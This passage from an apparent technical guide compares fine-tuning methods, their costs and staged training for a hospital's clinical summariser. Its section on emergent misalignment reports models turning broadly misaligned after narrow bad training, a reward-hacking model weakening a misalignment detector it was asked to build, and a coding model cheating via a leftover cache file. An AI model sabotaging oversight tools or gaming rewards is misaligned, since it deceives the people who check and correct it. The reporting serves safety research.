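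Ordinary questions didn't reveal the change. In conversation, the charter model stated the rules correctly and expressed a preference for them over profit about as often as before. A hospital will therefore learn little by asking its model whether it would guess a missing dose. To find out, it needs to give the model notes with missing doses and check the summaries for guesses.

Continual pretraining carries a similar risk, since clinical papers contain no refusals. Doll and colleagues' German medical run, described earlier, weakened instruction following, which depends on the same kind of training as refusals. It is therefore worth testing both after such a run, although a loss of one doesn't prove a loss of the other.

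Several remedies for forgetting should also help preserve refusals, but researchers have mostly tested them on knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the same collection that had weakened Llama 2's refusals. The model's accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary SFT and 1.7 points with self-distillation. Self-distillation also did slightly better on instruction following. It may protect refusals too, but the experiment didn't measure them.

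The evidence for on-policy training is a little more direct. Chen, Razin and colleagues included two safety tests among their measures of forgetting because fine-tuning often weakens safety training. Across all the measures combined, SFT caused clear losses and reinforcement learning caused no noticeable ones. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports a negligible loss of instruction following in a family of models after reinforcement learning.

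Training fewer weights is a less dependable safeguard against forgetting. In one experiment by Marek and colleagues, a 205-million-parameter model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Whatever method the hospital uses, it should add examples of the refusals it wants to keep to the training data, and repeat its safety tests after every round of training.

### Emergent misalignment

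Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues, who named this emergent misalignment in 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over people. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The flawed code was the same in both cases, so the effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote it.

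Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice. It appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause it. One explanation is that "give harmful advice" is a simpler change than "give harmful advice about medicine and nothing else", so it takes fewer parameters. A small adapter limits how much a model can learn, but a simple change can evidently still affect its behavior widely. A batch of careless medical examples could therefore make a hospital's model behave harmfully outside medicine, as well as teach it a few wrong facts.

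Reinforcement learning can start the same process without any bad examples, if the model finds a way to cheat. Anthropic's researchers saw misalignment spread from reward hacking on programming tasks to other behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage* describes one case in which the model was asked to build a tool for detecting misalignment and produced a weakened one. After RLHF, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming, where the problem had begun.

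A different remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, worked better. During training, they added a line to the prompt telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable. Prompts that strictly forbade reward hacking made the problem worse. The researchers' explanation, which mbgsec quotes, is that pretraining has taught the model to associate cheating with bad character. Permission breaks that association, much as the security class did in the coding experiment.

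mbgsec objects that if a fix depends on the wording of a prompt, "we have no fix". That goes too far, since the method did reduce the spread. But it leaves the cheating itself in place, so the hospital would still have to correct any program that rewarded empty sections under the right headings.

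## Data, compute and memory compared

Clinicians' time will probably cost the hospital more than its GPUs will. Continual pretraining needs the most text and computation, while RLHF needs far fewer tokens but a steady supply of human judgements. LoRA mainly saves memory and doesn't change what data is needed or who has to produce it.

### Who has to produce the data

Continual pretraining uses billions of tokens of unlabeled text, but engineers still have to find the documents, secure the rights, remove duplicates and, in a hospital, strip out anything that identifies a patient. SFT takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of example answers, written by people or a stronger model. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of comparisons.

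Lambert puts the 2026 price of human preference data at $1 to more than $10 per prompt, so 20,000 comparisons could cost from $20,000 to $200,000 or more. Vendors deliver the data in weekly batches, and a six-week contract for about $500,000 is considered small. Buyers discard more of the early batches, while the two sides are still settling the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

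Preference comparisons also become outdated as the model changes, so a team may waste them if it isn't ready to train when they arrive. Example answers for SFT can be stored until the team is ready.

Our hospital can't send records to a labelling company, so its own clinicians would do the work. Suppose that writing a summary takes 20 minutes and comparing two against the notes takes 5. Writing 5,000 summaries would then take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one person's working year, and so would making 20,000 comparisons. But the hospital already has summaries that staff wrote for their jobs, and checking 5,000 of those at 3 minutes each would take only 250 hours. Comparisons could well take more time than written examples here, although they usually take less.

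Lambert advises beginners to try AI feedback first, which would cut the cost of 20,000 comparisons to below $200 at commercial prices. RLVR needs no comparisons, but it still needs tasks and a way to check them. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the programming-tools company Cursor, describes one way to automate this. An AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The method still needed supervision because the model sometimes cheated. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

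### How the share of compute has grown

When InstructGPT was trained, further training took little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. SFT of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and the RLHF run took 60, or 1.6%.

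Post-training still took a tiny share of compute in at least one leading model at the end of 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU hours for pretraining and 5,000 for SFT and reinforcement learning together, which is 0.2% of the total. The 5,000 hours exclude work on DeepSeek's separate R1 models, from which DeepSeek-V3 partly learned to reason.

By 2026, some developers were using more compute for later training than for pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. For the next version, Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute. For Composer 2.5, BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a Cursor chart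 in which the company's own training makes up 85% of the total. The figures for these two later models include continual pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so they overstate reinforcement learning's share.

Lambert gives separate compute figures for SFT and reinforcement learning on Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. For SFT, the team tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which took about 37,000 GPU hours in total. Extending the best reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs took about 113,000 GPU hours.

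One reason for the shift is that extra pretraining brings diminishing returns. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, it was best to use most of it for pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieved little when it started from a weak model. The best share for pretraining fell as the budget grew. However, the growth in reinforcement learning is mainly in training with checkable rewards, such as tests on code, so it doesn't mean that a hospital's RLHF run has to be large.

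### A budget for the hospital's model

A common estimate, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also uses, is that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes 2 (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass takes 4. For 20 billion tokens of continual pretraining on an 8-billion-parameter model, that gives

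6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) = 9.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

The SFT estimate is based on 100 million tokens, about what the model would process in three passes over 5,000 summaries of 400 tokens, each with 6,000 tokens of notes. The notes don't count toward the loss, but the model still has to process them. Training would take 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about two thirds of that with LoRA.

For RLHF, assume GRPO on 320,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, with each answer used for one update. The reward model also has 8 billion parameters. Leaving out the prompts for now, each answer token takes the following number of operations per parameter:

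- 2 for the policy to write it
- 6 to update the policy
- 2 for the reference model to compute its probability
- 2 for the reward model to read it

Reinforcement learning therefore takes 12 operations per parameter per token, or about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ operations for 8 × 10⁹ parameters and 3.2 × 10⁸ tokens. LoRA reduces the update from 6 operations to about 4, so it saves only a sixth of the total. Training the reward model on 20,000 pairs of answers would add about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. DPO on the same pairs would replace both reinforcement learning and reward model training and take about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is another reason for the hospital to try it first.

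Prompt length can affect compute more than any of these choices. With 6,000 tokens of notes before every answer, the policy update, the reference model and the reward model all process seven times as many tokens. Even if the software processes the notes only once for each group of 16 answers when sampling, total compute rises about sixfold, to 1.9 × 10²⁰. Long answers have a similar effect. Cursor's coding runs can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at 100,000 tokens per answer our run would use more than three times as much compute as the continual pretraining.

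The share of compute that goes to updating the policy depends heavily on how the reward is produced. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and LoRA. In the runs with the highest reward, updates took about 72% of the compute when simple rules gave the reward, and 44% when a 7-billion-parameter model did. These shares follow mostly from the paper's assumptions about compute, rather than showing the best balance. It assumes that a LoRA update takes at least 85% as much compute as a full one, which is more cautious than two thirds. With 2 operations per parameter to read or write a token and 6 for a full update, this gives 72% and 43%. Wilhelm and Kao note that the lower share doesn't mean a model needs less learning when another model supplies the reward.

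To turn operations into money, assume a GPU with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. Real training runs well below the peak. Epoch AI, a research institute, assumes 15% to 35% of it for pretraining and SFT, 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU hour. On those figures, the costs are:

| Run | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
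| Continual pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 760 to 1,780 | $1,100 to $5,300 |
| SFT, 100 million tokens | 4 to 9 | $6 to $27 |
| RLHF, answers only | 43 to 171 | $64 to $512 |
| RLHF, with the notes | 260 to 1,030 | $390 to $3,100 |

Even the highest RLHF figure is far below $20,000, the lowest price for 20,000 human comparisons. However, each figure covers only a single successful run. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs, and the Tülu 3 team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters before its final one. The hospital can avoid much of this work by copying a published recipe, but it should still budget for several attempts.

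### Why sampling takes so long

Sampling accounts for only 2 of the 12 operations per parameter, but it can take most of the time because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. During training, the whole text already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens in parallel.

For every new token, the GPU also has to read all the weights from its memory. At 16 bits per weight, 8 billion weights take up 16 GB. If the GPU reads 3,000 GB per second, reading them takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds at peak speed. Generating the 320,000 answers one at a time would therefore take about 474 hours, although the arithmetic takes less than an hour and a half.

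Generating many answers at once shortens this time, because each reading of the weights is used for the whole batch. With 64 answers in parallel, the 474 hours fall to about 7.4. The real saving is smaller, because the GPU also has to read the stored keys and values for each answer, which take up more memory as the text grows. Answers also differ in length, so the GPU may spend a long time on the last few in a batch unless the software starts new answers in the free slots.

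### Memory for one model

Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model with Adam takes 128 GB of memory before activations, at 16 bytes per parameter. LoRA at rank 16 takes about 17 GB, of which 16 GB is for the frozen weights and 0.7 GB is for the adapter's 43.6 million parameters at 16 bytes each.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many GPUs as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more. The Lausanne hospital's server, with three 24 GB cards, couldn't hold the 128 GB needed for full fine-tuning. One card could hold the LoRA run with about 7 GB left for activations, which may be too little for long notes. But those cards have to load several models at 32 bits. At that precision the frozen weights would take 32 GB, so the hospital would have to split the run across two cards or use QLoRA.

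Continual pretraining and SFT need the same amount of memory for the same model and sequence length. Training on more tokens makes a run longer, but it doesn't add to the weights or optimizer states that the GPUs have to hold.

### How many models RLHF needs at once

RLHF with PPO uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. GRPO drops the value model, which leaves three. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and RLVR without a KL penalty needs only the policy.

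If all four models have 8 billion parameters, the two being trained need 128 GB each and the other two need 16 GB each, for a total of 288 GB. Developers can make the reward and value models smaller. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter versions even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

With LoRA, the policy and the reference model can share one frozen copy of the SFT model, because switching the adapter off restores the reference. If the hospital also used LoRA for SFT, it has to merge that adapter into the weights before RLHF begins. Otherwise, switching off all the adapters would restore the pre-SFT model, and the KL penalty would pull the policy towards the wrong reference.

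The same method works for the value model, because Ouyang and colleagues initialize it from the reward model. The hospital could freeze the reward model and train the value model as an adapter on top of it.

| Model | Memory with full fine-tuning | Memory with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 128 GB | 16.7 GB |
| Reference model | 16 GB | None extra; the policy with its adapter off |
| Reward model | 16 GB | 16 GB |
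| Value model (PPO only) | 128 GB | 0.7 GB, as an adapter on the reward model |
| Total for PPO | 288 GB | about 33 GB |

Sharing base weights between the policy and the reference model saves memory but not computation, because computing the reference model's probabilities still requires a separate pass with the adapter off. Many systems also keep another copy of the policy in software built for faster sampling, which adds at least 16 GB to either column.

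### Costs side by side

The table below uses the same assumptions as the hospital's budget. The RLHF rows are for GRPO with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. Their compute figures include the answers but not the notes or the training of the reward model. The adapter rows leave out the 16 GB model that the adapters run on.

| Run | Data | Human work | Operations | Memory before activations | Stored afterwards |
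|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining, all weights | 20 billion unlabelled tokens | Collecting and cleaning documents | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 128 GB | 16 GB model |
| SFT, all weights | 5,000 notes with summaries | Writing or correcting summaries | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 128 GB | 16 GB model |
| SFT, LoRA | 5,000 notes with summaries | Writing or correcting summaries | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 17 GB | 87 MB adapter |
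| RLHF, all weights | 20,000 comparisons, and notes to summarise | Comparing summaries | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 160 GB | 16 GB model and 16 GB reward model |
| RLHF, LoRA | 20,000 comparisons, and notes to summarise | Comparing summaries | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 33 GB | 87 MB adapter and 16 GB reward model |

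## Combining the methods in one training sequence

Developers who use all of these methods usually run continual pretraining first, then SFT, then RLHF or another kind of reinforcement learning. They have good reasons for this order but seldom test others. The best evidence comes from a few models that developers trained both with and without one of the stages.

### Reasons for the usual order

Continual pretraining comes first because it changes the model most, and its documents contain few requests or refusals. If the hospital ran it last, the model would lose some of what it had learned from SFT and RLHF. When Doll and colleagues continued pretraining an instruct model on German medical text, it lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

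SFT comes before reinforcement learning because a reward has little effect on answers that the model almost never gives. If a base model rarely lays out a summary properly, a few hundred examples could make such summaries common enough to reward. In *MDAgent2*, Shi, A and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write scripts for molecular simulations, with a reward that depended on running the script. They included some finished scripts in the SFT data so that the model would have seen the task before reinforcement learning began.

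Preference training also seems to need a model that already handles instructions well. Zeng and Huang (2026) adapted 3-billion-parameter Llama models to statistics in *StatLLaMA*. DPO lowered the GSM8K mathematics scores of two models that handled instructions poorly, from 33.9% to 27.9% and from 36.5% to 27.0%. It raised the score of a model built on Meta's own instruct version from 54.6% to 59.0%. Zeng and Huang suggest that a model that understands prompts poorly can't learn much from the difference between good and bad answers.

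Reinforcement learning usually comes last because it corrects the answers the model currently gives. If SFT then changes those answers, some corrections no longer apply. When Zeng and Huang ran more SFT after DPO, one pass over about 17,500 questions and answers lowered all three of their test scores. Stopping after 150 steps and halving the LoRA rank avoided most of the decline but didn't raise any of the scores, so their results don't support adding this stage.

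### Adapters at each stage

A team can choose an adapter or full fine-tuning for each stage. LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning in continual pretraining on billions of tokens, but it is often enough for SFT on a few thousand examples and for reinforcement learning. The hospital could therefore train every weight on clinical text and use adapters for the later stages.

The order matters for adapters too, because an adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. If the hospital trained ten department adapters and then continued pretraining the base model, the adapters would no longer match its weights. The hospital would have to retest all ten and probably retrain some.

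Averaging the matrices of two LoRA adapters is not a reliable way to combine them. In one version of their model, Zeng and Huang trained one adapter on conversation and another on statistical terms, then averaged the two A matrices and the two B matrices. But LoRA changes the model's weights by the product BA, and multiplying the averaged matrices generally gives a different result from averaging the products. Suppose one adapter has B = 2 and A = 3, and another has B = −2 and A = −3. Both change the weight by 6, but the averaged adapter has B = 0 and A = 0 and changes nothing. Averaging the products avoids this problem. The version with the averaged adapters barely improved on statistics questions, although it also differed from the better versions in other ways.

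### Composer 2

Cursor's Composer 2, released in March 2026, went through the whole sequence at very large scale. It is a coding agent that reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the code until it has dealt with a request. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token.

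Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a mixture of mostly code. Most of this training used sequences of 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase extended them to 256,000. It then ran a short round of SFT on coding tasks. The loss on Cursor's own codebase fell by about the same amount with each doubling of training.

To test whether lowering the loss was worthwhile, the team continued pretraining a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with three different amounts of compute. They then gave each version the same SFT and reinforcement learning. Versions with a lower loss before reinforcement learning earned a higher reward after it. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes this as "better base knowledge reliably translating into a better agent".

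Three versions of one model are limited evidence for "reliably". The experiment also stopped each run after the same number of steps, so the weaker versions might have caught up with longer training. The results do support doing continual pretraining before reinforcement learning when the number of reinforcement learning steps is fixed.

For reinforcement learning, Cursor used tasks modelled on its customers' work and ran them in a copy of its product. It trained all the weights with a form of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, and never used the same task twice.

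Cursor rewarded the model for correct and concise code, with smaller rewards for style and communication. It penalised faults such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. The team also watched for new behaviours during training. For example, the model at one point began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. The team sometimes added rewards to correct such behaviours.

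Another part of the reward was a penalty for effort:

cost(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort cost 2.0, while three more units after the first 99 cost only 0.3. The model therefore has a strong reason to be quick on easy tasks and little reason to give up on hard ones.

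Long tasks can involve more text than Composer 2 can process at once, so it summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code. Summaries that omit something the model needs later tend to lead to poor results, so training makes them less likely.

These are the scores in Cursor's own test set-up. CursorBench consists of tasks from the company's engineers, and the other two tests are public.

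| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the starting point | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4, a leading model at the time | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

The 25-point gain on CursorBench comes from the whole sequence, and the table doesn't break it down by stage. Some of the gain may come from practice with Cursor's tools. With a different set-up, Kimi's developers reported 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's score.

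During reinforcement learning, both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose. Rush takes this as a sign that the model learned new ways to solve problems. The increases are good evidence against the narrowing that other researchers have seen, but weaker evidence of new abilities, because the best score can also rise when the model finds a solution it already had more often. For example, if its success rate on a problem rises from 5% to 10%, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 34% to 57%.

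### What each stage added to three specialist models

Tests that add or remove one stage are more informative than comparing the first model with the last. *MDAgent2*, for example, reports a gain of 4.2 points on questions about molecular simulation, but this is the combined effect of continual pretraining and SFT.

*SLAI T-Rex* allows a better comparison because it tests the same SFT on its planning model with and without continual pretraining. The team had decided to use both stages after classifying the original model's mistakes. With one attempt per problem and no examples in the prompt, the model failed 661 times, and 199 of those failures involved the output format, the programming interface or the layout of the data. Adding five worked examples to the prompt reduced those 199 failures to 59. The model evidently knew many of these conventions already, so the team used SFT to make it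 follow them without examples.

Other mistakes were harder to fix. In one staffing problem, the model allowed a fractional number of workers and answered 28,125 instead of 28,250. It made the same mistake with examples in the prompt and when it had 16 attempts. The team attributed errors like this to gaps in knowledge and assigned them to continual pretraining.

The results only partly fit this division. Continual pretraining produced the 10.7-point gain mentioned earlier, on a test of whether the model sets up a problem correctly, when prompts contained no examples. With five examples, the gain was only 1.5 points. The original model scored 71.6% with five examples, while the fully trained model scored 59.4% without any. It therefore seems that a longer prompt could have provided much of what the documents added.

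The documents were also similar to SFT data, since many contained a problem, its mathematical formulation and a working program. The comparison has no version with continual pretraining alone, so it shows that continual pretraining helped before SFT, but not that SFT was needed after it.

For law, *PoliLegalLM* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller comparison. The researchers continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, 60% of them from law and government, and used more than 1.8 million examples in later training. The comparison uses LawBench and LexEval, which are public tests of Chinese law, and PoliLegal, which has 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on records such as hotline calls and police reports.

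| Training | LawBench | LexEval | LexEval, ethics only | PoliLegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99 | 55.02 | 55.80 | 78.10 |
| SFT | 60.63 | 57.38 | 46.57 | 84.45 |
| Continual pretraining and SFT | 60.94 | 59.53 | 50.13 | 86.85 |
| Both, then preference training | 60.95 | 62.15 | 63.67 | 87.35 |

SFT accounted for most of the gain on LawBench and PoliLegal. Continual pretraining added 0.3 to 2.4 points, a modest gain for a corpus seven times the size of the one our hospital has budgeted for. Preference training made little difference outside LexEval. Its largest effect was on ethics questions, where SFT had hurt performance.

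The last stage, which Huang and colleagues call reinforcement learning, was a form of DPO. The current model answered a batch of questions, and the team kept the questions it answered badly, judging by measures such as accuracy. They paired each bad answer with a reference answer, and also added a next-token loss on the reference answers.

Evon, from the Indian company Gnani.AI, is a warning about the last stage. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, adapted an Nvidia base model of about 32 billion parameters to English and eight Indian languages. The base model's vocabulary split each Indian-language word into 3.5 tokens on average, and adding 32,000 entries reduced this to 2.2.

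Raj and colleagues trained only the new entries' weights, on about 3 billion tokens, and froze the rest of the model. The new weights made up about 0.5% of the total, so this was parameter-efficient training with the continual pretraining objective. In their first attempt, the optimiser also shrank every weight slightly at each step, including the supposedly frozen ones, so the score on HellaSwag, an English test, fell from 79% to 34%. They fixed this by restoring the frozen weights after every step, and including 10% English text in the mixture brought the score back to 79%.

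Continual pretraining of the whole model on 1.27 trillion tokens then raised its average on Indian-language tests from 41.1% to 46.8% and lowered its English average from 70.6% to 68.0%. The learning rate that gave the lowest loss on mostly Indian text was ten times the one that best preserved English, and the team chose the lower rate. This complicates Cursor's finding about loss, because a lower loss is a good sign only if the text it is measured on represents everything the model has to do.

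After SFT, the model nearly always answered in the right script. Reinforcement learning on four kinds of checkable task then raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 51.0% to 85.8%, but 94% of that gain came from the model putting its final answer in the required box more often. None of the rewards depended on the language of the answer, but English answers happened to receive higher rewards. On a test of questions about Indian-language passages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

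The F1 score on those questions rose from 36.5 to 50.4 in a separate run that included a reward for using the right language, but fell to 17.2 in the run without it. The two runs also differed in other ways, so the language reward may not explain the whole difference. The reinforcement learning run that lowered the score took 763 GPU hours, compared with about 35,000 for continual pretraining and 17,000 for SFT. A hospital should therefore repeat its earlier tests after even a short final stage.

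### Starting from a base or an instruct model

Zeng and Huang compared three training sequences, and only the one that started from an instruct model improved on statistics. They conclude that the starting model is critical, but the sequences also differed in other ways.

| Starting model | Continual pretraining | Later training | Statistics, start to finish | GSM8K, start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
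| Base | Yes | SFT, DPO | 26.1% to 26.5% | 29.9% to 27.9% |
| Base | Yes | General instruction tuning, SFT, DPO | 26.1% to 26.1% | 29.9% to 27.0% |
| Instruct | No | SFT, DPO, brief further SFT | 37.6% to 41.5% | 64.4% to 58.8% |

Both sequences that started from the base model included continual pretraining, but the one that started from the instruct model didn't, so the study can't separate the effects of the starting model and continual pretraining. Separating them would require a sequence with continual pretraining from the instruct model or one without it from the base model.

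It is also a weak test of continual pretraining. The corpus consisted of excerpts from about 7,500 papers and 1,200 definitions. After two passes, the model's scores on statistics and on a general science test matched its scores before training to two decimal places, which suggests the training had barely changed it. Even the model from the successful sequence answered only 11 more of the 287 statistics questions correctly, which could partly be chance, and it got worse at mathematics.

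The results do show that a developer's instruct training is hard to reproduce. After training on about 115,000 public examples of general instructions, the base model was still far behind Meta's instruct version. If the hospital has a small budget, starting from the instruct model is safer, because the hospital couldn't afford to repeat Meta's training.

A base model makes more sense for a team that has the resources to do that training itself. Raj and colleagues, for instance, used about 15 million examples in the last stage of Evon's SFT. A team that starts from an instruct model can still use continual pretraining. The *SLAI T-Rex* team continued pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which could already follow instructions, and got a better result than with SFT alone.

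### Adding a weight difference

There is a cheaper way to combine new knowledge with a developer's instruct training. If the developer has published both the base model and the instruct model made from it, the hospital can continue the pretraining of the base model and then add the difference between the two:

new instruct model = continued base model + λ(instruct model − base model).

λ is usually 1, and a team can lower it to add less of the difference. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruct model and 0.46 after continual pretraining. With λ = 1, the new weight is 0.46 + (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.49. Doing this for every weight takes minutes and requires no training data.

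The method relies on the two changes not interfering with each other. Let a be the change from continual pretraining and b the change from instruct training. For small changes to the base weights θ, the loss on any text is approximately

L(θ + a + b) ≈ L(θ + a) + L(θ + b) − L(θ) + aᵀHb,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope of the loss in one direction changes as the weights move in another. If the last term is close to zero, the benefits simply add up. The term can grow as the changes get larger, so the method is riskier after 20 billion tokens of clinical text than after one billion. The models also need to have the same structure. For example, the 32,000 vocabulary entries added to Evon have no counterpart in Nvidia's instruct model, so there is no difference to add for them.

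Raj and colleagues tested a closely related operation on one of their unreleased models, which had improved at code and general knowledge but no longer tended to give short answers to questions about a passage. They moved its weights halfway back to those of an earlier version, which recovered 41% of the lost performance on those questions. Moving the weights the opposite way made the problem worse. On-policy distillation, with the earlier version as the teacher, recovered 84%.

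So adding a weight difference can carry over some behaviour with almost no compute, but perhaps not all of it. The two Evon versions were also closely related, and long continual pretraining could move the base model much further from its original weights. The hospital could reasonably try adding the difference first, then test instruction following and refusals, and probably do a small amount of SFT.

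### The case against separate stages

Developers can also mix the specialist text into the first pretraining instead of saving it for later. Some researchers use the term "finetuner's fallacy" for the belief that fine-tuning a large ready-made model is cheaper because someone else has paid for the pretraining. They argue that this belief ignores the cost of running the larger model afterwards.

In one study, researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. Some models saw only general text, while for others up to 5% of the tokens came from a specialist collection of about 300 million tokens on chemistry, music or mathematical proofs. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same specialist collection. Seeing specialist text during pretraining lowered the final loss on that text by 0.8% to 2.0%, and these models forgot less general text during fine-tuning.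 On proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model with this early exposure did better than a 3-billion-parameter model without it.

At a 5% share, a model had gone through the specialist collection 33 times before fine-tuning began, yet it overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model seeing the text for the first time. The general text around each specialist passage seems to limit memorisation, and the model then has less left to learn when it trains on specialist text alone.

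Mixing general text into fine-tuning, known as replay, has some of the same benefit as early exposure. With 10% general text, a model with no early exposure learned music better, so replay can help with learning as well as prevent forgetting. But the model still did worse than one with early exposure and no replay.

These results matter most to companies that pretrain their own models. The researchers estimate that a small model with early exposure to specialist text becomes cheaper overall than a larger fine-tuned one after about a trillion tokens of use. At 7,000 tokens for each of 50,000 letters a year, our hospital would take about 2,900 years to reach that volume. Its corpus is also small, and when the researchers had only 30 million tokens of specialist text, they got better results by adding it during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining than by including it from the start.

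The hospital can still overlap the stages by putting some example summaries into the continual pretraining corpus and keeping some general text in the SFT data. Huang and colleagues did something similar within SFT. They first trained their model to predict court judgments, then kept those examples as 20% of the data when training it on other legal tasks.

### From human rankings to several teachers

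In 2022, InstructGPT's later training relied mostly on examples and judgments from people. Olmo 3, released in 2025, went through similar stages of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, but other models supplied its preference pairs, and programs checked many of the answers in the final stage.

Some recipes of 2026 go further and split reinforcement learning into several separate runs. The developers make copies of one SFT model and train each copy in a different field, such as mathematics, code or conversation. These specialists then all teach a single student through on-policy distillation, with a different specialist scoring the student's answers for each kind of prompt. In the simplest form, the student minimises

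L = E[Σ KL(p_student ‖ p_teacher)],

where the sum runs over the tokens of the student's answer and the teacher depends on the prompt.

One reason to train specialists separately is that rewards are hard to mix. Raj and colleagues tried to combine a judge model's scores with program-checked answers in a ratio of 70 to 30. The software discarded groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, since these provide no training signal for GRPO. This removed 35% to 49% of the program-checked groups and none of the judged ones, so the real ratio was closer to 80 to 20. With separate runs, each field can have its own rewards and training length.

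Adding specialist teachers doesn't necessarily increase computation, since each answer needs only one of them. Each extra teacher takes up memory, but very little if the teachers are LoRA adapters on the same frozen model.

Evon's repair, which used only one teacher, gives some idea of what the student keeps. The student was the version trained against the judge, and the teacher was the version from before that training. Distillation recovered 81% of the lost performance across six tests, including translation, even though the prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The student kept about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but it lost 2.6 points on an instruction-following test and 4.8 on school mathematics in Indian languages, because distillation changed behaviour that hadn't needed repair.

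With several teachers, the team also has to decide which one handles a prompt that belongs to two fields. A mathematics specialist might correctly solve a problem written in Tamil but answer in English, and the student would learn to do both.

Human comparisons play a small part in the specialist models described here. Zeng and Huang call one of their stages RLHF, but Google's Gemini wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers for the statistics pairs. Another model labelled the 98,327 pairs behind Evon's judge. Raj and colleagues haven't checked that judge against the preferences of people who speak the languages. Huang and colleagues used reference answers, and Cursor designed rewards for the behaviour it wanted.

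Human preferences can still reach such models indirectly. An instruct model may have learned from human comparisons before a specialist team downloads it, and a teacher model can pass those preferences on to its student through its token probabilities. The preferences will be those of whoever made the earlier comparisons, so if the hospital's clinicians want a blunter style than most chatbot users do, they will have to provide their own examples or comparisons.
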